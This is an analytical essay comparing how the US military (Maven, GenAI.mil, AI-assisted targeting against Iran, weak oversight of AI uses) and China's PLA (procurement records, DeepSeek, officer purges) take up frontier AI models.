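China's government has broader legal powers over its AI companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Once the state has declared a defence mobilisation, a 2010 law lets it requisition civilian property and make companies prioritise military needs. The Communist Party has branches inside most large private companies.

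Chinese regulators can pressure a company without using any of these laws. In November 2020 they halted the record share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. A Chinese lab seems very unlikely to refuse the military's terms in an open letter and then win in court, as Anthropic did in California.

A Chinese lab's licence terms probably do little to restrain the PLA. The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited all military use, but PLA units have still sought to acquire DeepSeek's models.

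A government that can demand a model may still not get a company's best engineers to work hard on military problems. Chinese labs also have commercial reasons to avoid working with the PLA. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted Zhipu's access to American technology by putting the company, now called Z.ai, on a trade blacklist for helping to modernise China's military. Other labs that want foreign customers or rent computing power abroad have seen that military work can lead to such restrictions.

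These powers make it less likely that a dispute over terms would keep the PLA from using a leading Chinese model, but they cannot make that model as good as an American one. If the best Chinese models remain several months behind, the US military could lose one of its three leading suppliers and probably still buy a better model than any the PLA can requisition. It would lose that advantage if the other two suppliers also refused its terms, or if only the missing supplier had a capability the military urgently needed.

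## How the United States military takes up AI

A contract with a leading lab gives the US military the right to use a model, but staff officers must still wait for the Pentagon to approve it, put it on the right networks and connect it to their data. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said in September 2026 that getting from a public call for proposals to permission to run a product on military networks "could be 18 months", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). American models have mostly led Chinese ones by four to eight months, so this stage alone can take more than twice as long as that lead.

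### From the budget to daily use

Money can be the first delay, because the Pentagon plans its budget well before it spends the money. Maven started in 2017, but it was March 2026 before Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven's software platform, Maven Smart System, a program of record, which is a formally approved program with its own place in the budget. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports a 2027 budget request of $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

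The new request is about 0.2 percent of the budget of the Pentagon, which *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) calls a nearly $1 trillion organisation. The older Bloomberg estimate of 1 percent covered all military AI. The new request covers two programmes and leaves out autonomous weapons, data centres and the AI inside other systems, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the total share has risen. A small share is also weak evidence of slow adoption, since software licences cost far less than ships and aircraft.

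Contracting has become faster. Stanley said choosing a vendor now takes less than ten days instead of months, thanks to an online marketplace and to agreements exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. A vendor can satisfy the requirement for competition with a five-minute video. About 90 percent of the wording in these contracts is standard, and Stanley's office is testing AI that drafts them. Horowitz and the office's former head, Plumb, think AI can cut drafting from weeks to hours.

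Security approval takes much longer. A product needs an "authority to operate" before anyone can use it on a military network, and Stanley called this one of the clear bottlenecks. ChatGPT is a good example. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff commercial AI tools, starting with Google's Gemini. Officials said then that ChatGPT and others would soon follow, but ChatGPT did not arrive until 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had spent months on security testing. Even then, the approval covered only unclassified work, including sensitive unclassified data.

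The military does its secret and top-secret work on separate networks, where a model has to run without the public internet. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models there, through a partnership with Palantir that began in November 2024. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of approved AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight on 1 May 2026, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). But approving a vendor is quicker than installing its model. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology, said these networks "take a lot of work to integrate on". In September, one of his deputies still described extending GenAI.mil's models to the secret and top-secret networks as a plan.

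The model then needs data. Maven drew on 179 sources at US Central Command in 2024, many of them in incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that too much of the military's data was "stranded" in separate programmes, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He ordered every part of the department to catalogue its data within 30 days.

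A project can fail because a model is hard to connect to existing equipment, even when the model works. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, describes such a failure in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Engineers adapted Maven's image recognition to run on drones, trained it on a huge amount of data from the Indo-Pacific, and showed that it could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But they had to integrate it separately with each type of drone, the algorithms came late, and offices fought each other. Some drone makers also said they didn't need Maven's algorithms because their own were fine.

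Testing general models and training people to use them is harder than it was for older military AI. The military could test an image recogniser once because it does one task and stays the same, but a language model does many tasks and changes with each version. Users also have to learn when to trust it, which may differ from task to task. The Pentagon has not finished working out which of its jobs involve AI. It planned to label those jobs by September 2026, but told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that it needed more money to finish.

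The last step is to change how a unit works. Stanley said the most successful organisations had done this instead of automating their old procedures. Commanders who once waited hours for a satellite image now get one within minutes, with possible targets already marked. A staff that meets only twice a day to discuss new images would waste most of the time saved. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of over 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but a difference that large must come partly from reorganising the work.

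Better models can speed up the coding needed for integration, as well as writing tasks such as drafting contracts and security approval paperwork. Stanley's office is trying to use models to draft both. But a model can't accept the risk of a security breach on an official's behalf or make one service share its data with another. Testing may even take longer as models improve, because users will give a more capable model more kinds of work, and it can fail differently at each.

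### Data and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that a military needs good data and sound judgement as well as good AI. They treat machine learning as a way to make predictions easily, which means filling in missing information from available information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. To act on the prediction, a military also has to judge what matters, including which tanks are worth attacking and how much risk to civilians it will accept. Good data and sound judgement become more valuable as predictions become easier to make, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make people more important in war.

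Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that a military can safely automate a task if the data is good and everyone agrees on the goal, as in some maintenance and logistics. If the data is good but the goal is hard to define, people should decide with a machine's help. The most dangerous case, which they call premature automation, is a clear goal with poor data, because the machine then makes mistakes quickly and with high confidence. They also expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complicated, since someone has to collect the data, check it and protect it from the enemy.

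Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before ChatGPT, and language models do more than label pictures. Sean Batir, formerly the chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. This work looks a lot like judgement, and officers may need to do less of it as models take on more. But a model's plan still depends on the data it receives and on someone's decision about what the operation is for. Manson similarly argued that faster targeting in the invasion of Ukraine would not have corrected Russia's failure to assess Ukraine's will to fight.

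If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, a better AI model improves a decision only when prediction was the weak part. A headquarters with outdated maps or unclear aims would therefore gain little from its country's lead in AI.

### Maven from 2017 to 2026

Stanley recalls Maven as a team of about 45 people in the Pentagon. Its first public task was to search drone video, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. Cukor also wanted a digital map on which an officer could click on a dot to get a target's coordinates and attack it. After Google left, Cukor took this idea to Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System.

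Manson thinks the system's first real operational use came in 2022, in support of Ukraine. At first the algorithms did badly, because nobody had trained them to find tanks in snow. The US team gathered more satellite images and pressed its contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight. Soon the team was passing locations to the Ukrainians, who sometimes acted on them within seconds. The algorithms improved so quickly because the team had urgent work, new data and direct contact with the engineers.

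Use of Maven Smart System then spread rapidly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number had been doubling every six months. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) and related coverage report that the system had passed 100,000 users by September 2026. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or field, now use it. Officers used to move information by hand between eight or nine programs to get from finding a target to attacking it, and now they can do the whole process in one. The Pentagon is adding logistics, supply and budget data, partly because the war with Iran showed that planners needed a 90-day picture of their munitions.

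Maven supports both sides of the argument about adoption. It took about five years to reach serious operational use and nine to become a program of record. But once the data feeds, approvals and trained users were in place, the military could add a new capability much faster. Engineers connected Claude to Maven in late 2024, and about 15 months later US forces were using the model in a major war.

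### The January 2026 strategy and GenAI.mil

Hegseth tried to make that speed normal in a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, published by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that the military could not work with models that were "months or years old". He set the 30-day deadline for deploying newly released models and made meeting it a main criterion for buying them. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in law.

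The memo also set up seven "pace-setting projects". One tests new ways to fight with drones and other AI systems, another develops AI agents for planning and managing battles, and GenAI.mil is a third. Each had to give a first demonstration within six months, and every service and command had to name at least three projects that would follow their example soon after. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* argues that this requirement turns the seven projects from a set of pilots into a way to spread AI across the department, which has historically struggled more with adoption than with invention.

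Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and had said nothing about the projects' status. The 30-day target seems realistic for a supplier that already has approval, since the Pentagon integrated one version of Gemini within four days. It looks much less realistic for a new supplier, because ChatGPT took more than eight months. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June repeated the demand to deploy new models within a month. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but did not provide money for that work or name an office to do it.

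GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, has spread quickly. When the second Trump administration took office, about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its three million staff had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 were using it nearly every day, according to Harper. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week, so the exact number is uncertain. Staff had also built 100,000 agents with the platform by April.

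Most of this is office work, such as writing documents and filling in travel forms. The Pentagon says it saves time, but *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) found little evidence on whether the results were any good. The increase, from 80,000 users to 1.5 million, is large in percentage terms mainly because the starting point was low. Hegseth told the AI office in a memo to measure both usage and the effect on missions, but nearly all the figures officials quote in public are about usage. Through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon gave most of its workforce a frontier model within a year, but it has not yet shown that this makes the armed forces better at fighting.

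### Operation Epic Fury

Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, was the first large test of a frontier model in war. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House's total included over 2,000 command-and-control, 1,500 air defence and 1,450 industrial targets.

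Maven use grew month on month during the campaign, by 38 percent on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. At one point the military was using about 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. By the article's estimate, a heavy civilian user uses up to 250,000 a day, so the military was using as many as at least 80,000 heavy users would.

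Sources agree less about what the AI did. Maven combined radar, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture, and suggested which unit could best strike a target and with what weapon. Kane and Chaudhry, citing The Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first day. A source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting. Manson, whose account falls somewhere between these two, says language models did not find targets in images but sped up the steps around that work.

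The Pentagon has also credited xAI's Grok with helping to deliver 2,000 strikes in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's finding that Anthropic had supplied all of Maven's language models up to that point, unless Grok was running in another system. Claims that any one model was responsible for a certain number of strikes deserve little weight.

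It is also unclear how much of the tempo came from AI. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Kane and Chaudhry say only that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Maven did not exist. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile if both describe the number of targets the military was able to strike. CSIS's figure may instead come from estimates of how many targets analysts could process. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and how many targets planners chose before the war.

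An official estimated that Maven with Claude could process 5,000 targets a day. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign and averaged about 340 a day, which suggests that analysis did not limit the campaign. They could presumably have found more targets than they had the weapons, aircraft or reasons to attack. If so, a model six months newer would have added few strikes, although it might have helped commanders choose better targets.

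Claims about what AI achieved go further than the evidence. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI helped leaders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react, but the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense any specific examples from the war. The White House said every target was a legitimate military target, but news organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings. The count of targets measures only how much the military attacked, and Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz months later. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who interviewed Manson, compared such figures to the body counts of earlier wars, which led the Pentagon to think it was winning.

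### What haste can cost

On the first day of the campaign, a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base. Klare reports that, in Central Command's preliminary assessment, US intelligence maps did not show that it had been converted to civilian use, and the building went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology.

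These explanations are compatible. The maps would have been just as wrong without AI, and the US military has bombed the wrong buildings before. But speed makes old data more dangerous. If 1 percent of the entries on a target list are wrong, a list of 100 contains one mistake on average and a list of 1,000 contains ten. If people have the same total time to review the longer list, they also have a tenth as long for each target. They may come to approve whatever the system recommends, a tendency known as automation bias. Stanley proposes that people and machines check each other's work, which could reduce errors if the people have enough time.

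Haste can also slow adoption. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if the Pentagon squeezes testing into 30 days, nobody will know how a model tends to fail until its users find out through bad experiences. Those users would then stop trusting the model and work around it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute adds that sharing data more widely gives spies and hackers more to attack, and that the 30-day rule may increase the military's dependence on a few suppliers.

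In his memo, Hegseth accepts these drawbacks, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This position is easier to defend in some wars than in others. In a naval battle against China, a delay of minutes could lead to the loss of a ship, and few civilians would be nearby. Manson reports that people expect the military to accept more risk there than in a city. US aircraft already dominated the skies over Iran, so taking an extra hour to check a fixed target such as a building would usually have done little harm.

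### Oversight and reorganisation

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, suggests that the Pentagon has expanded its use of AI faster than its safeguards. The report examines Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. The programme's 2022 plan assumes that trust speeds up adoption, because people hesitate to use tools they don't understand. By February 2026 the department had 378 uses of AI to keep track of.

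The Pentagon's main working group on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO report. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had problems the group could have helped with. The office in charge of the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished in April.

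GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said none of their system's requirements matched the principles of Responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system's output. The Marine Corps said the tools for checking AI were not available on classified networks, where mistakes may matter most. Ten examples cannot represent the whole department. The report is better evidence of weak oversight than of slow adoption, since GenAI.mil gained more than a million users while most of these posts were unfilled.

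The Pentagon has repeatedly reorganised its AI leadership. It created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, replaced it in 2022 with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and in August 2025 moved that office from the deputy secretary's direct supervision into the research and engineering branch. Plumb and Horowitz warned at the time that the move would add bureaucracy and signal that AI was still experimental. They argued that the old arrangement worked, citing a set of command-and-control tools that the office got to a first working version in 18 months and deployed worldwide six months later. Plumb had led the office, so she is not a neutral judge of the change. Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, said the move had let it work much more quickly, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). GenAI.mil launched four months after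 the move, which supports his claim, at least for office software.

The Department of War renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The change followed an order from President Trump that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence", and does not reflect any new technology. Changes of staff matter more. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whom the Pentagon had appointed to run Maven Smart System by August, no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty. The Pentagon would not say who was in charge of Maven. Frequent staff changes could hurt adoption, because many of the remaining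 barriers are disputes that only a senior official with enough time in the job can settle.

### Is the US military still five years behind?

How long US forces have taken to adopt AI has varied widely. Scharre gave his estimate of a five-year lag in December 2025, the same month GenAI.mil opened.

| What US forces took up | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New version of Gemini | Commercial release to integration | 4 days |
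| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Announcement of the plan to launch | Nearly 9 months |
| Claude in Maven | Palantir partnership to use in Iran | 15 months |
| Joint command-and-control tools | Start of work to worldwide deployment | 24 months |
| Maven's image recognition | Start of project to use for Ukraine | About 5 years |
| Maven's target recognition on drones | Start of project to regular use | Not achieved by March 2026 |

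These intervals start and end at different points, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. But five years is clearly too long for general models in headquarters and offices. The military can now give its staff a new model from an approved supplier within days or weeks, and it can start using a new kind of model in a war in little over a year. Five years or more still seems plausible for AI built into weapons, where engineers have to fit software to many types of hardware. Organisational change may take that long too. About one in six of the department's staff used GenAI.mil nearly every day in September, but many of them were probably doing the same work as before, a little faster.

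A lab lead is therefore worth more to the United States than Scharre's figure implies, at least in decision support. If US staff get new models within weeks, they can use a capability months before Chinese labs can match it. Their gains depend on their data, their judgement and how well they have reorganised their work.

Computing power may become another limit. Stanley said after the Iran campaign that his biggest fear had been that the department might not keep up with demand for AI, rather than the adversary. The United States has plenty of chips, but the military needs capacity on its own networks at every level of classification. In September Stanley said the department should save computing power by choosing models of the right size for each task. For much of its routine work, the military may therefore choose a smaller and cheaper model over the best one American labs can offer.

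## How China's military takes up AI

Nobody outside China has figures for the PLA like the Pentagon's count of GenAI.mil users. Outsiders rely mainly on official speeches, military journals and thousands of purchasing notices. These sources give a fairly good picture of what the PLA wants from AI but a poor one of what its units use.

### Intelligentized warfare

China's leaders divide the PLA's modernisation into three overlapping stages. The first, mechanisation, gave it modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and the second, informatisation, linked them through data networks. The third, "intelligentization", uses AI to support commanders' decisions and automate operations. Chinese strategists expect this to revolutionise war, according to *China's AI Arsenal*, by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET has studied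 the PLA's purchases of AI in more detail than almost anyone else.

Intelligentized warfare builds on the PLA's theory that wars are contests between systems. A modern military depends on critical points, such as command centres, sensors and communication networks, and the PLA aims to paralyse its enemy by striking them. It wants AI to search huge amounts of data to find those points and help direct the strikes before the enemy can react.

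A doctrine like this can speed up adoption, because officers have already thought about how to use a technology before it arrives, as US Navy officers had with carriers. Officers who ask for AI are also following Xi Jinping's instructions to the PLA, which should make it easier to get money and approval. But a doctrine can be wrong, as the Royal Navy's early ideas about aircraft were. Takagi, a Japanese colonel, raises the same possibility about China in the title of a 2025 article, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*

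### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces its history. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, mainly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence policy. The government has used the term less in public in recent years, but its goals seem unchanged.

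The policy can speed up adoption in two ways. China's state-owned arms makers have struggled to develop AI, and the PLA can save time by buying products that commercial companies already sell. Opening contracts to more bidders should also put pressure on the arms makers, which once faced little competition. The Foreign Policy Research Institute calls the result a "whole-of-nation diffusion model", in which a commercial technique enters the PLA through a small purchase and then spreads through follow-on contracts and changes in doctrine.

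Most of this helps the PLA obtain technology faster. Its units still have to train people and change how they work, and a civilian supplier can do little to speed that up.

### What the purchasing records show

An early CSET study found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. McFaul and colleagues later collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The two studies counted different things, so comparing their totals doesn't show how fast purchases grew. In the later study, the number of awards between May and December rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

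The contracts were small compared with China's military spending, which is several hundred billion dollars a year. About three quarters of the notices listed a value, and these added up to $535.5 million over two years. The data exclude secret contracts, which could be much larger.

McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. But the state-owned firms' contracts were worth $242.9 million in total, compared with $100.8 million for the private companies, and were on average over four times as large. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital, the most successful private company, won 20,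 including one for a system to process and translate speech.

This is reasonable evidence that civilian firms now do a real share of military AI work, though some may have hidden ties to the state. It is weaker evidence that military-civil fusion is the reason, since China's technology industry was growing quickly anyway. The old suppliers still dominate major weapons. One exception is Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, which sold the PLA a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a company not owned by the state supplying a complete weapon system.

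For CSET's other large study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 of the PLA's public requests for AI-related goods and services from the same two years. They translated the requests with a language model and then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

Many of the requests concern American strengths at sea and in space. The PLA wanted algorithms to recognise submarines from sonar data, predict underwater temperatures (which affect how sonar works), combine satellite and radar data to track ships, and work out the orbits and likely capabilities of satellites. It also wanted systems to help commanders plan, and one request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests were for translating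 Ukrainian documents, forecasting social unrest abroad, and building a library of faces and voices to make deepfakes in at least ten languages.

Much of this does not require a frontier model. An algorithm that picks out a submarine from background noise is a narrow tool, and its quality depends mostly on recordings of submarines. The American labs' lead gives the US military little protection against such tools. The lead matters more for the planning and forecasting systems, some of which required large general models.

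The total of 9,000 also calls for some caution, because Probasco and colleagues count anything that supports the development or use of AI, including data collection. One request for a security system covered more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. The collection also includes early announcements of plans to buy, so some projects may appear more than once.

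Many requests gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver. The short deadlines and small budgets suggest that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. Bresnick and colleagues conclude that China is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting that small improvements with existing technology will add up. If they do, most of these projects will suffer little from China's labs being some months behind.

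The PLA's three to six months can't be compared directly with the 18 months that a product can need to get onto American military networks. The Chinese figure is the time a company has to deliver something after signing a contract, while the American one runs from a call for proposals to permission to operate. How long the PLA takes to approve software for its own secure networks is unknown. Many of its requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies.

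### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

The PLA was asking for Chinese language models by October 2024, when a notice called for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports this, citing an investigation by two US House committees. About 80,000 people at the Pentagon were using generative AI at around the same time, so the notice does not show that the PLA was ahead.

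The PLA's interest in AI grew after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that named DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts. Dozens of documents is a small number for a platform that carries around 25,000 notices a day, but many other tenders may leave the choice of model to the supplier. In an October 2025 article carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters counted a dozen tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen.

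ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the PLA has since also explored using Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on isolated networks to write software and run agents. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a set of computers on which staff practise attacks and defence. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

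The committees also found that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not know what the visitors had discussed.

Many of these models have open weights, so the PLA may be able to use them very soon after their release. The models also give Chinese military researchers less reason to train systems on the outputs of American models, as some have done.

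Chinese military experts disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology credit it with running well on Chinese chips and needing less energy to train than models like GPT-4. Experts at an army academy point out that R1 is too large for small drones. The more compact V3 fits better but reasons less well and sometimes produces dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence research institutes that evaluated DeepSeek also report unstable response times and tests too small to give reliable results. Cheung and Lau conclude that adoption is still at an early stage.

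### Tenders, prototypes and fielded systems

News reports often treat a tender as if it were a weapon. The table shows how far the public evidence goes for five systems.

| System | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Robot dogs that scout in groups and clear explosives | The PLA issued a tender in November 2024 | Whether anyone supplied them |
| DeepSeek for a cyber range | The PLA issued a notice in July 2026 | Whether the range uses it, and how well it works |
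| Speech processing and translation | iFlytek Digital won a contract | Whether units use the system regularly |
| Norinco P60, a vehicle powered by DeepSeek | Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled it in February 2025 | How it performs outside demonstrations |
| TB-001 combat drone | The PLA's missile force has flown it near Japan and Taiwan | How much of its work depends on AI |

The drone is the only one of the five with clear evidence of operational use, but AI's role in it is the least certain. The P60 appeared within weeks of R1's release, which left little time for serious integration or testing.

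Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. That would be 3,600 times faster, but Reuters could not verify the claim. The comparison also doesn't account for the quality of the system's assessments, and planners would be unlikely to examine 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours as carefully as they would a few.

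### What holds the PLA back

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its officers have had little chance to find out which AI tools help in battle, and its engineers have little combat data. Bresnick and colleagues note that military AI needs data that is not on the internet, such as classified pictures of weapons and the electronic signatures of enemy radars, and that the PLA lacks many of these data sets. The United States has just collected a lot of such data over Iran. China can gather some in peacetime by watching American ships and aircraft, which may be one reason for so many requests about sensors.

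Chinese military writers have acknowledged some of these weaknesses. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 articles that officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Many of these writers worried that the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI, although they also saw AI as a chance to catch up. The articles predate ChatGPT, and writers seeking bigger budgets have reason to stress how far behind they are. But more recent complaints about DeepSeek's small tests and unstable outputs suggest that evaluation remains a problem.

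Another difficulty is that the PLA is the Communist Party's army and its decisions are highly centralised. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that this may keep it from making good use of AI that supports decisions. A headquarters that produces a plan in minutes gains little if it has to wait hours for permission to act on it.

Bresnick and colleagues add that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's officers to cope with a fast-moving war. Those leaders may therefore want AI to make up for weak commanders. This gives the PLA a strong motive to adopt decision-support systems, possibly stronger than the Pentagon's. But if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that AI makes human judgement more valuable, an army whose officers have poor judgement will get less from the same software, and those officers would be the least able to notice when it is wrong.

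The purge of senior officers has worsened the shortage of experience. In January 2026 investigators opened cases against General Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior officer, and General Liu Zhenli. *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026) reports that both were among the few serving generals who had seen combat, Zhang in the 1979 war with Vietnam and Liu in later border clashes. It also cites a CSIS estimate that China has probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022. In September the Politburo expelled Zhang and Liu from the Party and the military, according to *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (The Straits Times, 2026). *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reports that after 33 more Party expulsions on 29 October, only two of the seven seats on the Central Military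 Commission, which commands the PLA, were still filled.

It is hard to say how this affects AI adoption. Xi has promoted new generals to key commands, and some of them may be keener on AI than the people they replaced. Fear of a corruption charge could also make procurement more honest. But CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that acting or unconfirmed officers seem to fill many other senior posts. Such officers are unlikely to start a reorganisation that takes years and might fail. The US Navy's carriers benefited from Admiral Moffett staying in one job for 12 years, and few senior Chinese officers can now expect to stay that long.

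Chips are a smaller problem for the PLA than for China's labs. Still, Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology told Reuters that US restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". Reuters also found 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, and only 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend, from researchers at that university and seven others with close military ties. Patents tend to reflect hardware a laboratory already owns, so Chinese chips may make up more of the PLA's newer purchases than these counts suggest.

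### Is China good at spreading technology?

Jeffrey Ding thinks China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to cloud computing, through which many businesses get AI. In 2018, more than 85 percent of US firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve their work. He also cites a Chinese ministry's estimate that the country was short of five million AI workers, and argues that censorship makes it harder to offer language models to the public.

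All of this evidence is from 2024 or earlier and concerns the civilian economy, but it might still apply to the PLA. Large state-owned companies avoided outside cloud services because they worried about security, and a military has more reason to worry. The PLA also has to compete with technology companies for scarce engineers, as the US Army once competed for electricians.

China's response to DeepSeek suggests that the country can now spread AI faster than Ding's figures imply. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, ports and major city governments had begun using generative AI within two months of R1's release, although many areas lacked the computing power and energy to follow quickly. But early adoption can be shallow. Cheung and Lau found that local police used DeepSeek mostly for basic tasks such as drafting documents, and most Pentagon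 staff seem to use GenAI.mil the same way.

Manufacturing is the best evidence against Ding's view. According to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, China built its robot industry with early state support and dozens of competing companies, whose components also go into military products. In February 2026 a state-linked Chinese firm showed a production-ready robot dog that carries four anti-tank missiles. China also makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors. In a long war, being able to replace thousands of lost drones could matter more than having the best software in each one.

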